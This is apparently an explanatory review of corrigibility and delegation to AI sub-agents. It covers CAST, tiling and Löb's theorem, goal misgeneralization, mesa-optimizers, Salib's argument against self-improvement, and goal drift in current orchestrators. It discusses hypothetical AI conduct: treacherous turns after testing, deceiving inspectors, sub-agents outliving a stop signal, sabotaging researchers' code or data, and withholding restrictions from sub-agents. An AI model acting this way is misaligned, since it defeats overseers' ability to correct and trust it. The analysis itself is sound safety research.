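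The principal may not want to keep that power, however. In one story by Potham and Harms, the principal orders the agent to kill a burglar. The agent warns that nobody could correct this afterwards and suggests disabling the burglar instead, but obeys when the principal insists. In another, the agent serves several people and refuses to stop listening to some of them unless they all agree. Either story could apply to a principal who asks for a sub-agent that nobody can stop.

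The agent's tests of its copies can also fail, because an agent that is mistaken about who its principal is will test its copies against the same mistake and approve them. Potham and Harms leave the question of how corrigibility can survive self-modification to later research. They propose training models with from 7 billion to more than 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) to test whether corrigibility holds in larger models, but report no results. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, Harms said that effectively nobody was working on corrigibility full-time. He also called his own plan "extremely dangerous" and said it would be much wiser to slow down research on AI capabilities if possible.

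### Whether this is just an ordinary goal with corrigibility added

Hudson answered Harms's posts in *Simplifying Corrigibility* (2024), which recommends reducing corrigibility to a bare minimum and solving that first. In a discussion with Harms, Hudson said designers could apply corrigibility as a modifier to almost any goal, and suspected that CAST was some other goal with this modifier attached. For example, Harms's agent draws cats when its principal asks for cats, and that obedience looks like a goal in its own right.

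Harms replied by asking Hudson to imagine two corrigible agents, one of which started out wanting paperclips and the other diamonds. If both use all their spare time and money to become easier to correct, they will behave identically, so corrigibility, the supposed modifier, has replaced their original goals. If the second agent makes diamonds in its spare time, it is using time it could have used to look for its own flaws. Harms would call that agent only semi-corrigible, because somebody still has to decide how much correction is worth giving up for diamonds. As for the cats, he regards an order as one way a principal corrects an agent, so an agent that ignored the order would be taking power from the principal.

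Hudson accepted the description of the diamond-making agent but was still willing to call it corrigible. Hudson considered writing useful criticism of oneself a separate property that people might also want.

In the building site example, the disagreement is over whether the designers or the AI must anticipate dangerous sub-agents. A diamond-maker with added corrigibility will make its cranes stoppable if its designers included a requirement about cranes. Hudson later wrote such a requirement as a penalty, which depends on a list of actions that create the wrong kind of agent. Harms's agent should look for dangerous sub-agents without a list, since finding them is part of its only goal.

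But an agent with that goal never has a reason to consider the job finished. It could go on testing its crane software for years, which is the waste that worried Soares and colleagues. Potham and Harms include a story in which the agent follows a tired principal around to make itself available for correction. It stops only when the principal explains that they need rest to correct it well. People would probably need to set similar limits on how thoroughly it checks its sub-agents.

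Harms argues for giving an agent only one goal mainly because any other goal gives it motives to resist correction. Omohundro described the same tendency of agents to protect their final goals. If the final goal is the principal's ability to make corrections, protecting it means keeping that ability intact, in the agent's successors as well as in the agent itself.

### What Harms now doubts

Harms still believes in the general approach, but in 2025 he withdrew his mathematical definition of the principal's power. The definition took how well things go by some set of values when the principal acts on those values, and subtracted how well they go by the same values when the principal holds and acts on different ones. An AI could therefore raise the score by making the second case terrible.

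The AI could do this by obeying people whenever their actions didn't match their real values, and ruining the world whenever they matched. Since people's actions usually do reflect their values, Harms concluded that the AI would ruin the world. A subtraction causes the fault, as it did in utility indifference. The calculation with the three buildings doesn't depend on the subtraction, but it can't replace a working definition.

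The definition would also have to exclude manipulation. In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* (2026), Steven Byrnes argues that people's goals are partly unsettled and easy to influence, which makes it hard to distinguish good advice from brainwashing in a principled way. Harms's agent should refuse to build the persuasive sub-agent that causal indifference would allow, because that sub-agent would reduce the principal's power. But whether the agent refuses will depend on how it distinguishes persuading the principal from informing her.

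Harms also thinks that the picture of a valley hides how different two AI systems can be inside, even when they accept correction almost equally well. An AI that is nearly corrigible might therefore need a completely new design to become fully corrigible, and a change that large could make it worse. He adds that engineers might remove every visible sign of a problem and leave the problem itself, like mechanics who stop an engine from making a noise without finding the cause. An agent testing its own copies could make the same mistake.

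Jeremy Gillen, a former MIRI researcher, convinced Harms of some of this. In their recorded discussion, *AI Corrigibility Debate*, Gillen doubts that attempting CAST would make a superintelligent AI behave better if people had to succeed on an early try.

### Goals that are only means

In *Instrumental Goals Are A Different And Friendlier Kind Of Thing* (2025), Wentworth and Lorell look for the same behaviour in the ordinary intermediate steps of a plan. They begin with somebody whose only final goal is to bake a chocolate cake. Once the cake is done, this person doesn't care if the oven melts. But buying cocoa powder is only a means to the cake, and a shopper who smashes the eggs on the way out has made the cake harder to bake. The goal of getting cocoa therefore carries an unstated limit on what the shopper may damage.

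They then set the cake example in a restaurant with several chefs, who all want the restaurant to succeed. A chef who bakes a cake for one customer doesn't know what the next will order, so the chef has a reason not to waste ingredients or ruin tools. The chef also has a reason to put the eggs where the others expect them, or to say where they are. Clean plates, counter space and money are useful for almost every dish, so the chef tries to leave plenty for everyone. If the cake were the chef's final goal, the chef might grab all of these at the start.

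A sub-agent that behaved like this chef would have no independent goal. Crane software that lifted steel only to help finish the building would stop when the plan changed, and wouldn't take electricity that the pumps needed. It would also keep its movements predictable, since other machines have to work around it.

To treat lifting steel as a means, though, the software needs information about what the steel is for. A maker that specifies only "lift steel" has in effect given it a final goal. To avoid this, the maker must also supply the larger goal, a connection to somebody who knows it, or the limits that would otherwise go unstated. That takes some of the resources that the maker saves by giving its sub-agents narrow goals.

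Even with the larger goal, the software might not accept correction from people. A chef devoted to the restaurant's success will cooperate with the other chefs but may still resist an owner who wants to close it. Wentworth and Lorell recognise that such a chef might also be willing to harm a taxi driver in another city. They hope that dropping the final goal would extend the chef's consideration for colleagues to outsiders. The resulting agent would avoid interfering with whatever is useful for most goals, so it would rarely obstruct anyone.

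### Objections from the restaurant's critics

One reader thought that the chefs cooperate because they share a final goal, so calling their work instrumental adds little. The reader agreed that no agent would want "incorrigible limbs", and that a maker will therefore tend to build sub-agents it can control. But the reader thought the important question was whether people can build an AI that stays as controllable as a limb after it becomes far more powerful than they are.

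A defender of the proposal replied that it was about sub-goals rather than the sub-agents in the objection. Each sub-goal is a problem to solve within limits that protect the other sub-goals. If roughly the same limits appear under many different final goals, an agent could follow them without knowing anybody's final goal. It might even build many robots, as long as building them didn't obstruct other plans and the robots remained available for those plans.

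The reader found this helpful and pointed out that an agent working on part of a larger goal can protect that goal either by checking each action against it or by keeping to small, local, reversible changes. An agent with no final goal has nothing to check against, so it must rely on limits to the changes it makes. The reader expected strict limits either to paralyse the agent or to leave gaps it could exploit. A corrigible agent can ask its principal when unsure, but an agent with only instrumental goals may not have one.

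Another commenter suggested using prices instead of strict limits. A single AI running a large project could charge each part of its plan for crane hours, floor space and noise, so that no part used more than its contribution to the project justified. The defender liked this version and compared corrigibility to respecting a widely useful system of property rights. Pricing would suit a team of sub-agents quite well, although the reader noted that some harms, such as damage to reputation, may be too hard to price.

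Other comments described cases in which good plans have to obstruct somebody:

- A head chef may close the restaurant for several months to add more seats. This serves the final goal, but the other chefs can't cook or earn anything in the meantime.
- Rules that keep a kitchen useful to chefs do very little for the cockroaches. An agent that protects only what most goals require could neglect people in the same way if their needs are unusual.
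- In war and law enforcement, one side's plan consists largely of making the other side's plans fail, so avoiding interference is impossible.

These objections weaken the proposal less for sub-agents than for the AI that builds them. Sub-agents on one project usually share a purpose, and their maker can tell them what it is. Wentworth and Lorell suggest training a system to work alongside many copies of itself on a variety of tasks and seeing what happens. This experiment could show whether the copies cooperate, but it would also need a test in which a human tries to stop them all.

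### Whether capable agents tend away from deference

MIRI researchers have long considered corrigibility "anti-natural". Harms, writing as Raelifin, explained the term in a forum comment. Some ways of thinking, such as keeping track of scarce resources and bottlenecks, are useful for nearly everything, so any process that selects for intelligence will also select for them. A goal is anti-natural if an agent has to learn to think in ways that oppose these to achieve it. Training an agent for such a goal therefore works against the training that makes the agent capable.

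A principal who takes a day to approve each new crane program is a bottleneck. The managing AI has learned to remove bottlenecks everywhere else and must make an exception for this one. So must its sub-agents, and their sub-agents in turn. If each generation has a 99 per cent chance of preserving the exception, and the chances are independent, the exception has about a 61 per cent chance of lasting 50 generations.

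Yudkowsky thinks that corrigibility probably has a core simpler than human values as a whole, but that an AI is unlikely to learn that core from examples labelled by people. By Christiano's account, Yudkowsky thinks an AI might seem corrigible while it is less capable than humans, then act in extreme and unforeseen ways when it becomes more intelligent and reconsiders the same principle. Yudkowsky would therefore rely on a solution only if people could write it down and check it themselves.

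Christiano disagrees that deference would be a principle the AI might someday reconsider. He expects training on supervised steps of reasoning to shape how the AI thinks, so that deference affects whatever it considers. He also argues that an agent becomes less likely to mispredict its overseer as it gets smarter. That is a good answer to the worry that a capable AI would misunderstand the overseer, but it is less convincing about whether the AI would keep caring what the overseer wants. Christiano admits that learned corrigibility can't by itself protect against failures of reliability.

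Assistance games offer some evidence against the strongest version of MIRI's claim, because they show that planning ability and deference can coexist, at least while the agent has something to learn from people. MIRI's researchers can reply that nobody has shown how to train such deference into a large AI model.

If makers do better with sub-agents they can redirect, as Holtman expects, selection for capable AI systems should favour makers that keep control of their sub-agents. MIRI's argument is therefore weaker for the relationship between a maker and its sub-agents than for the one between people and the maker. A managing AI that truly defers to its principal will also want her to be able to control the sub-agents.

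## How sub-agents could acquire independent goals by mistake, and what harm could follow

An AI may want sub-agents that share its goal and obey its principal, but mistakenly build ones that do neither. The firm that hired an eager manager, by contrast, deliberately chose a manager with a different goal because it expected to gain. The AI may be unable to prove that a sub-agent is trustworthy, it may train one that learns the wrong goal, or it may not know its own goal well enough to pass it on.

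### Why an agent can't simply prove that its successor is safe

Suppose the AI managing the building site acts only if it can prove that the action is safe. It is considering a successor that follows the same rule and reasons the same way. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found in 2013 that the AI can't approve this successor by ordinary proof, even though it would be trusting only its own way of reasoning. Researchers call this the tiling problem. An agent "tiles" if it can approve a successor like itself, which can approve another, and so on, like identical tiles covering a floor.

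*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (Weaver, 2013) explains why delegating is harder for an AI than acting. The AI needs one proof to approve an action, but to approve a successor it has to accept in advance every judgement the successor might make. It therefore needs a general rule that anything the successor can prove is true. Since both use the same proof system, accepting this rule would mean trusting all of its own proofs.

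A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 rules this out. It covers any system that can do ordinary arithmetic and reason about its own proofs. If such a system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can prove P itself. To see why, let P be any claim at all, such as "these cranes are safe", and give the AI the rule of trust. Then take a sentence L that refers to itself:

L = "If L is provable, then P is true."

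1. Suppose the AI could prove L. It could then also prove that L is provable, because it can check its own proofs.
2. L and "L is provable" together give P, so a proof of L would lead to a proof of P.
3. The AI can follow this reasoning, so it can prove "if L is provable, then P is provable".
4. The rule of trust adds "if P is provable, then P is true". The AI can therefore prove "if L is provable, then P is true".
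5. That sentence is L, so the AI has proved L.
6. A proof of L leads to a proof of P, so the AI can prove P.

The same reasoning works for any P. The AI could therefore prove, without looking at the cranes, both that they are safe and that they are dangerous, so its proofs would be worthless.

A successor might be perfectly loyal even if the AI can't prove it. The danger lies in how the AI responds when it lacks that proof. It could refuse to build any successor, or build one with a weaker proof system, since a stronger system can verify a weaker one. But if each level can verify only the level below, an AI that starts at level ten has no levels left after ten successors. The AI could also stop requiring a reason to trust its successors. *Embedded Agency* warns that such agents may put a task off forever, because each one assumes that a later one will do it.

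### What later work on tiling achieved

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff themselves found two ways around the obstacle. As Weaver describes them, both produce an endless sequence of agents in which each can justify starting the next and none falls below a fixed level of proving power. But the agents need odd beliefs. In one version, their theory implies that a stronger and widely used mathematical theory contains a contradiction. In the other, an agent trusts its successor's proofs only while an unknown number stays above zero, and the number falls by one at each handover. According to a comment on the forum post *Tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism*, the agent never learns anything about this number, so it can always approve another successor.

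Researchers proved these early results only for simple kinds of agent, first satisficers and then "meliorizers", which try to improve on a fallback plan without looking for the best one. A proof that a satisficer can approve another satisficer also doesn't rule out that it will build a maximiser instead.

The obstacle also arises for agents that don't do arithmetic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) finds that several standard logics that economists and computer scientists use to model agents' knowledge and belief become inconsistent once the agents can form self-referring sentences like L. It proposes two logics that avoid this.

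Another way around the obstacle is to have agents reason with probabilities instead of certainties. Armstrong noticed that the obstacle doesn't apply to such agents, though he didn't prove that they tile. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches basic tiling results for agents that maximise expected utility. According to an unsigned note, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, the paper's theorem shows that such an agent has no strict preference for modifying itself, provided its starting beliefs are coherent and it already knows every logical consequence of what it knows. No real system meets the second condition. An agent with no strict preference for modifying itself may also be indifferent to doing so, and the AI that was indifferent to its shutdown button had no reason to keep a stop feature when keeping and dropping it were equally good.

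It is unclear how much any of this matters in practice. Demski's 2024 post *Seeking Collaborators* treats tiling as the general question of when one intelligence can trust another, including whether people can trust an AI. One reader preferred to assume that the upper level of a learning system stays fixed while the part it trains becomes very powerful, because this might make proofs easier. Weaver mentions similar restrictions, such as letting a machine rewrite only certain parts of its code, or letting the second agent prove theorems but not act. On the building site, the AI could be allowed to rewrite how the cranes steer but not how they stop. This restriction would protect the cranes it already has, but wouldn't cover the next program it writes from scratch.

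### Goals that training didn't intend

An AI that trains its sub-agents has no proof that they will pursue the goals it intends. In training, a program tries many behaviours, an objective function scores the results, and the process strengthens whatever scored well. The score depends on behaviour during training, so two programs with different goals can earn the same score if their goals lead to the same behaviour there.

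*AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (Salib, 2024) describes an experiment by Langosco and colleagues in which an AI earned rewards for opening chests. Each chest took one key, and there were always more chests than keys, so every key was useful. The researchers then put the AI in an environment with twice as many keys as chests. It still collected all the keys before opening the last chest, although half were now useless. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization. The system was small and simple, but the result is clear evidence that training can produce an unintended goal.

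Salib gives three reasons to expect the same of capable systems:

- Many goals go together with the intended one during training, so a system's first successes will probably come from pursuing one of the others, and later training may build on that.
- A simpler goal is easier to plan for. Natural selection favoured creatures that left descendants, but somebody deciding what to do in the morning gets further by thinking about breakfast than about great-grandchildren.
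- A system that aims directly at a high score may look for ways to tamper with the scoring, and developers discard systems they catch doing so.

*Embedded Agency* describes a more worrying form of the problem, which Hubinger and colleagues set out in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). A search through many possible programs may find one that itself searches for ways to reach a goal. They call the outer search the base optimizer and the program it finds a mesa-optimizer. If the base optimizer's goal is to make pizza, the mesa-optimizer's goal may be to knead dough. The mesa-optimizer's goal has to be useful for making pizza in the examples the base optimizer checks, or the search would have rejected the program. But it also has to be simpler than the whole problem, or the inner search would save no work. So the two goals are likely to differ, and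 a capable program may find situations where it can better reach its own goal by departing from the base optimizer's.

Suppose the managing AI trains crane software by rewarding it for each beam it puts in place, and the building needs every beam placed in training. The software might learn the goal of finishing the building or the goal of putting beams in place, since both would earn the same rewards. If it learned the goal of putting beams in place, it has an independent goal that neither the AI nor its principal chose.

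### Why the maker can't just copy its own goal

The AI might try to avoid this by training the crane software on the same objective function that shaped the AI itself. Salib gives an example of how this could fail. People train an AI to make paper clips, and it learns to value *bending metal* into clips. It then uses the same objective function to train a more capable AI, which finds that casting clips is faster and learns to value casting. The new AI does better on the objective function but fails the first AI's actual goal, because it will take metal that the first AI wanted to bend.

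The maker could in principle pass on the goal it has actually learned, but Salib points out that this goal is spread across billions of parameters in a form nobody can read. The maker would first need to understand its own workings, which is much the same problem that researchers trying to align AI systems with human goals have not yet solved.

Testing usually exposes ordinary faults. A program that misbehaves in 1 per cent of situations, for example, has only about a 5 per cent chance of passing 300 random tests. But a mesa-optimizer that understood it was in training could behave well in order to survive, then misbehave once the tests were over, which Bostrom calls a treacherous turn. Demski and Garrabrant suggest simulating the end of training repeatedly, so that a program can't be sure when the tests have finished. They doubt that this method would converge well, because a program can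 fail just once, at the moment when failure does the most damage.

Programs that should print only 1s, where a single 0 would be a catastrophe, illustrate the limits of testing. Some programs print 1s for an extremely long time before they print a 0. To be certain that a program is safe by watching it run, an observer would have to wait at least as long as the slowest such program of the same length takes to print its first 0. That waiting time grows with program length faster than any function a computer could calculate. In many cases, reading the program's code would be much faster, if somebody could understand it.

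### Delegating a goal one can't state

Even a perfect training method would need a specified goal. *Embedded Agency* uses the term "robust delegation" for the task of making a more capable successor serve one's own goals, and compares it to royal succession or to founding an organisation that keeps its purpose after the founders have gone. The maker decides exactly what the successor will be like, but the successor is more intelligent and will face situations the maker can't understand. If the maker can't fully specify its goals, it can't guarantee that the successor will share them.

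Even a successor that tries to help is in a difficult position. Demski and Garrabrant compare it to someone helping a toddler achieve its goals. The toddler may believe things about the world that make no sense, and the helper could get it to appear to want almost anything by asking the right questions. A very capable crane program asked to respect the wishes of a much simpler managing AI could face the same problem.

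A maker in this situation usually has to give its sub-agent a measure that stands in for the goal. Suppose the managing AI can't define good progress, so it asks for as many beams per day as possible. By Goodhart's law, hard pressure on such a measure tends to break its connection with what the maker wanted. *Embedded Agency* distinguishes four ways this can happen, which on the building site might look like this:

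- The measure is only roughly right. The software with the highest count is partly good and partly lucky, so it will disappoint.
- The measure works at ordinary speeds and fails at extreme ones. Lifting a little faster brings the building forward, and lifting at the crane's limit cracks the frame.
- The measure goes up with progress without causing it. On days when the site goes well, many beams go up, but putting up beams before the foundations set won't make the site go well.
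- Another agent deliberately exploits the measure, for example by cutting each beam in two and delivering it twice.

The maker can also ask somebody to judge the results, but a sub-agent told to win an inspector's approval has a reason to deceive the inspector. Daniel Dewey suggested removing this motive by having the sub-agent predict the results of each plan and score them by the inspector's *present* standard before acting. A plan to deceive the inspector then scores badly, because deception violates that standard. Somebody still has to specify the standard. If the sub-agent learns the standard from people, it may find it easier to change them than to satisfy them.

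A sub-agent's ability to keep learning could partly make up for a vague starting goal, but its maker may damage that ability without noticing. *Utility-Learning Tension in Self-Modifying Agents* (Wang et al., 2025) finds that a change that improves an agent's performance can reduce its ability to learn, and proposes an extra check on each modification to preserve that ability. A maker that chose successors only by performance could end up with one that could no longer learn what its maker had meant.

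### Would a cautious AI hold back?

An AI that understood all this might decide not to build a more capable agent. Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, argues that most AI systems able to improve themselves would have good reason not to. People fear AI more capable than themselves because high ability is compatible with any goal, because most goals give an agent a reason to seek resources and protect itself, and because nobody knows how to align it. These reasons apply equally to an AI considering a stronger successor. Salib imagines a paper-clip AI that builds a more powerful AI to collect steel and realises its mistake when the new AI starts taking apart the paper-clip AI's hardware.

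His prediction depends on the order in which AI systems acquire three abilities. He expects them to recognise the danger early, since an agent needs an idea of its own goals before it can improve itself on purpose. He expects them to learn to build better AI next and to align it last, because there seem to be many more ways to build a capable AI than one that is also loyal. AI systems would then stop at roughly human ability until they had solved alignment, and people would have a chance to solve it first. If alignment were easy, AI systems wouldn't pause, but people would probably have solved it too.

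Supporters of the usual view reply that a smarter agent is better at nearly everything. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, an online companion to a book by Yudkowsky and Soares, concludes that AIs that can improve themselves probably will. Salib doesn't dispute the advantage, but he doubts that the AI could count on its successor to use it for the same goals.

Suppose a more capable sub-agent is worth 50 to the AI if it is loyal and −100 if it isn't, and not building it is worth 0. The AI should build it only if the chance that it will be loyal is above two-thirds.

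*Competition* lowers that threshold. If a rival is about to overtake the AI, holding back may be worth −40, which makes building the better choice at any chance of success above 40 per cent. Salib answers that AI systems may cooperate better than people because they can show one another their code, can predict exact copies of themselves, and will be few at first. But he concedes in a footnote that showing code helps only if the rival can understand it. An AI that can't read its own goals well enough to pass them on probably can't read a rival's well enough to trust its promises.

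People are also competing, and may build stronger systems whatever the AI prefers. Salib suggests that AI systems could prevent this by corrupting researchers' data or adding bugs to their code. Such sabotage might slow development, but only if the AI systems had already escaped correction. An AI system that accepted correction would advise against building the successor, then build it if its principal insisted.

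*Overconfidence* is a harder problem for Salib's argument. An AI that wrongly believes it has solved alignment will act exactly like one that has. If the true chance of loyalty is 50 per cent and the AI believes it is 90, it expects to gain 35 from building a successor, when the average result is a loss of 25. Only one AI has to make this mistake. If 20 AI systems could each build a successor, and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of making the mistake, the chance that at least one does is about 88 per cent. Salib reports that GPT-4 could explain the danger of one AI building another, but a system that can do so may still misjudge or ignore the danger.

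*Copying* avoids the alignment problem in one respect, because an exact copy needs no new training and has the same learned goals. But Salib objects that large groups often behave in ways none of their members want, as happens in governments and corporations. He also argues that if the AI's goal refers to itself, as in "maximise the metal that *I* bend", each copy is a competitor. He thinks such goals are likely because training usually rewards a system for what it does itself.

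That second objection is strong when an AI's goal refers to the AI itself, but weak when the AI wants the office block finished and doesn't mind who finishes it. Salib also concedes that millions of human-level AI systems could together amount to a superintelligence if people let them coordinate freely. His argument gives an AI a reason to be wary of training a stronger successor, but much less reason to hesitate before starting a thousand copies of itself or a thousand weaker helpers.

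### How errors build up over generations

If sub-agents build sub-agents of their own, a small risk at each step can add up to a large one, as it did for deference. If each generation has a 0.99 chance of keeping the original goal intact, independently of the others, the chance that the goal survives falls to about 0.5 after 69 generations and about 0.37 (0.99¹⁰⁰) after 100.

The calculation assumes that nobody looks for failures, that a lost goal is never recovered, and that failures in different generations are independent. The table shows the results of changing one assumption at a time.

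| How the goal is passed on | Chance that it is intact after 100 generations |
|---|---|
| Nobody checks | 0.37 |
| Each maker detects nine out of ten failures before starting its successor, and rebuilds until one passes | 0.90 |
| Nobody checks beforehand, but in each generation somebody outside has a 20 per cent chance of restoring a lost goal | 0.95 |
| Every generation uses the same method, which has a 99 per cent chance of always working and otherwise always fails | 0.99 |

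Checking a sub-agent works only if the check can detect the kind of failure that occurs. A system that checks only for crashes and missed deadlines won't detect a sub-agent that behaves well until the tests are over. The system also has to compare its successor's goal with the original goal. If each generation compares the next one's goal only with its own, small changes can pass every check and add up to a different goal.

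Restoring a lost goal requires someone who still has it and has enough power to impose it. An agent whose goals have drifted is unlikely to help. In a forum version of his argument, Salib points out that a successor with new goals would want to keep them, not return to its maker's. Christiano's hope that errors will shrink from one generation to the next therefore depends on agents whose beliefs about what people want have drifted, but who remain willing to be corrected.

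A shared method makes a long chain of sub-agents safer on average, but the whole chain then depends on one assumption. In the 1 per cent of cases where that assumption fails, every descendant loses the goal at once, and none of them can notice.

The risk also depends on whether the managing AI builds its sub-agents directly or in a chain. If it builds 100 directly, with the same 1 per cent risk for each, it should expect about one bad sub-agent and 99 good ones to compare it with. In a chain of 100, where each sub-agent builds the next, one early failure compromises all the later ones. A principal worried about drift therefore has good reason to limit the number of generations, even where many sub-agents are acceptable.

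### Harms that loyal sub-agents can cause

Sub-agents can do a great deal of damage without any will of their own. Those that keep running after the AI that made them is shut down will keep carrying out its plan, and they may also multiply. Suppose the AI has started 1,000 sub-agents and the stop signal reaches all but five. If each survivor and each new copy starts one more copy a day because more workers would finish the job sooner, there will be 5,120 after ten days.

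Loyalty offers a remedy. Before the principal switches off a maker that accepts correction, she can have it recall the sub-agents that still obey it.

Groups can also produce results that none of their members intended, even when every member has the right goal. Suppose the site's electricity supply can carry 100 kilowatts, and ten machines normally draw 9 each. Each machine's software calculates that it could draw 12 and finish sooner, because the total would be only 93 if the others stayed at 9. If all ten do so at once, they draw 120, the supply fails, and everything stops, including the pumps that keep the trenches dry. The machines needed a shared limit or a way to signal their plans to one another, rather than better goals.

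### What independent goals add

Loyal sub-agents on the same project may get in each other's way, but each has a reason to yield a crane when it learns that another can make better use of it. Sub-agents with independent goals have no such reason, so one whose goal is to place beams and one whose goal is to move earth will compete for the same ground and power as long as both are running, and each may gain by disabling the other.

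An exact copy of an AI with a self-referring goal can also have an independent goal, even though nothing went wrong in the copying. It will keep lifting steel when its maker would rather lift the steel itself.

The maker may then try to stop its creation, and Salib observes that a creation that expected this would have a reason to destroy its maker first. The fight could harm people who depended on either of them but took no part in it. However, conflict doesn't always require independent goals. Two AI systems working for rival firms may each build perfectly loyal sub-agents, and these will fight over the same land because their makers' goals conflict.

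Independent goals also make it harder to establish who is responsible for harm. Suppose a crane injures a passer-by. The client chose the building, one company runs the site, another developed the managing AI, and that AI wrote the crane software through several layers of sub-agents. If the machines were pursuing a wrong goal that a person gave them, investigators with a good record of who started each agent, and with what instructions, should be able to find the person who stated the goal badly or failed to provide a stop feature. If the crane software learned its own goal in training, every instruction in that record may be sensible, and investigators would have to look for the fault in parameters that nobody can interpret.

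## What AI systems that direct other agents do now

The orchestrators in current products create a sub-agent by starting an existing language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text, and telling it in ordinary words what to do. Unlike the managing AI on the building site, they don't usually train their sub-agents or write them line by line.

### How an orchestrator starts a sub-agent

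*AOrchestra* (2026) describes an orchestrator that creates sub-agents whenever it needs them. Delegating is just one more action it can take, like running a program. Each time, it chooses four things, which on the building site might look like this:

| What the orchestrator chooses | Example |
|---|---|
| Instructions | Plan the steel lifts for the third floor |
| Context | The drawings for that floor and this week's deliveries |
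| Tools | A scheduling program, but not the controls of the cranes |
| Model | A cheap one, because the job is routine |

The orchestrator in *AOrchestra* can also learn from experience. Its training weighs success at the task against resource use, which may include the amount of text processed, the number of tool calls, time and money. Repeating a safety rule makes a sub-agent's instructions longer, so training favors it only if the measure of success depends on the rule. The same pressure leads an orchestrator to give its sub-agents narrow goals.

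In Claude Code, a programming assistant made by the AI company Anthropic, each sub-agent has its own context window, which is the text a model can take into account at one time. Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* explains that the sub-agent does a side task in this window and returns only a summary, so search results and logs don't fill the main conversation. Users can define types of sub-agent, and the main model delegates a task to one whose description fits. In an example from Anthropic, a sub-agent that reviews documents can read and search files but has no tool for changing them.

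An ordinary sub-agent in Claude Code starts without the main conversation, while a "fork" inherits all of it. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) recommends telling each sub-agent the exact question, the permitted sources, tools and actions, the form of the answer, what counts as success, and when to stop and report uncertainty. It warns users never to give a sub-agent the task "fix everything".

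*Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026) describes an orchestrator in a project that translates mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check. The orchestrator sets each sub-agent's role, instructions, files and model, and can add background notes, such as a list of false statements with a counterexample to each. The sub-agent can't see the orchestrator's conversation, so it works only from what the orchestrator gives it.

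A sub-agent's aims come partly from its brief and partly from the training of the model it runs on. The orchestrator writes the brief, but its only control over the training is the choice of model. If it starts another copy of its own model, the copy has the same learned tendencies, including any flaws, but still gets its current task from the brief.

The sub-agents' work therefore depends heavily on how well the orchestrator writes their instructions. *SemaClaw* (2026), which describes a system for building personal AI agents, calls the use of ordinary language both the strength and the risk of delegation, because it is flexible but software can't check it as it would a form with fixed fields. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) adds that sub-agents generally can't see the whole task. If an orchestrator divides the task badly, its sub-agents may each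 do their part well and still produce something useless.

### Whether an orchestrator's limits reach its sub-agents

The software that runs the agents sets some of their limits. In *MS-Eval* (2026), a test of how well AI systems delegate, sub-agents inherit the orchestrator's tools and file permissions unless a configuration file overrides them. For example, if the orchestrator can't open a payroll folder, its sub-agents can't open it by default.

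Inherited permissions can also work against safety. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, a user can give a sub-agent a strict permission mode, but the setting has no effect while the main session is in any of three modes that let it act with less supervision. Interactive sessions start in one of these three modes by default. For a reviewer that can't change anything, the handbook therefore recommends restricting the sub-agent's tools instead.

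Other limits exist only as instructions. Suppose the client tells the managing AI not to buy steel from a certain supplier, and the AI starts a purchasing sub-agent without passing this on. The sub-agent may buy from that supplier because the price is good. It hasn't disobeyed anyone and has no goal of its own, since it would have bought elsewhere if it had known. Armstrong imagined an AI that gets around a limit by building a sub-agent the limit doesn't cover, and here the same thing happens because the managing AI forgot to mention the limit.

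A fork would have seen the client's instruction. An ordinary sub-agent would also have seen it if its orchestrator had followed the handbook's advice to list permitted sources, though this works only if the orchestrator remembers the rule when it writes the list.

Direct experimental evidence on this question is scarce, and documentation shows only what developers intend their software to do. An experimenter could give some orchestrators a rule that slows their work and others a rule that doesn't, then count how often their briefs omit the rule and how often sub-agents receive it but break it. If both groups omitted their rule equally often, the cause would probably be carelessness, but if the omissions were mostly of the rule that slows work, that would be evidence for Armstrong's worry that a system has a reason not to pass on its restrictions.

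### Goals that drift

Researchers have studied more closely whether an agent keeps to its goal over a long task. In *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike and colleagues (2025) gave agents a goal while investing in stocks, then pressured them to pursue a competing goal. Every agent they tested drifted to some extent. The drift was significantly smaller when the agent's instructions stated the original goal strongly.

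They measured drift with two scores. One counts what the agent does wrong when it invests. The other counts what it fails to undo, such as failing to sell stocks that suited only an instrumental goal. The second score comes close to the test for an independent goal.

An agent may also keep the wrong stocks because it overlooked them or is continuing the pattern of its earlier decisions. At the end of each run, Arike and colleagues asked the agent what its goal was, and a second model sorted the answers into the original goal, the competing goal and a mixture. An agent that kept the wrong stocks but names the original goal was probably careless, while one that names the competing goal may have changed its aim. The answers aren't proof, since a model's account of its own goal can be wrong.

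Newer models are better at keeping to their goals. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), most of the leading models, told to maximise profits for a fictional hedge fund, kept to that goal under similar pressure. But when given the record of a weaker agent that had already drifted, they often continued the drift instead of correcting it. How well a model followed the order of priority among its instructions did not predict whether it would resist the drift.

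When agents delegate, they often hand their records to one another. A fork inherits the whole conversation, and under the rules in *MS-Eval*, orchestrators should resume an existing sub-agent when it already has relevant context. Both methods preserve the client's instructions, but they can also preserve an earlier agent's mistakes. A fresh sub-agent avoids those mistakes but may miss any instruction that its brief leaves out. If the client's instructions are short, an orchestrator could mostly avoid both problems by copying them word for word into a fresh sub-agent's brief.

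An agent that continues its predecessor's drift from the assigned goal hasn't necessarily acquired a new goal. It may have inferred that the client wanted the change, as a new employee might reasonably do on finding that a colleague had bought shares in wind farms for a year. An experimenter could test this by telling the agent plainly that its predecessor had made a mistake. If the agent still kept buying the same shares, the case for an independent goal would be much stronger.

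The drift can also come from how a team divides its work. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines goal drift as a temporary sub-goal coming to dominate the overall task. In a team, this happens when an agent puts its role's objective ahead of the team's task. For example, an agent assigned to search for evidence might keep searching after the team has enough. The paper proposes training another agent, by trial and error, to steer the others back to the task.

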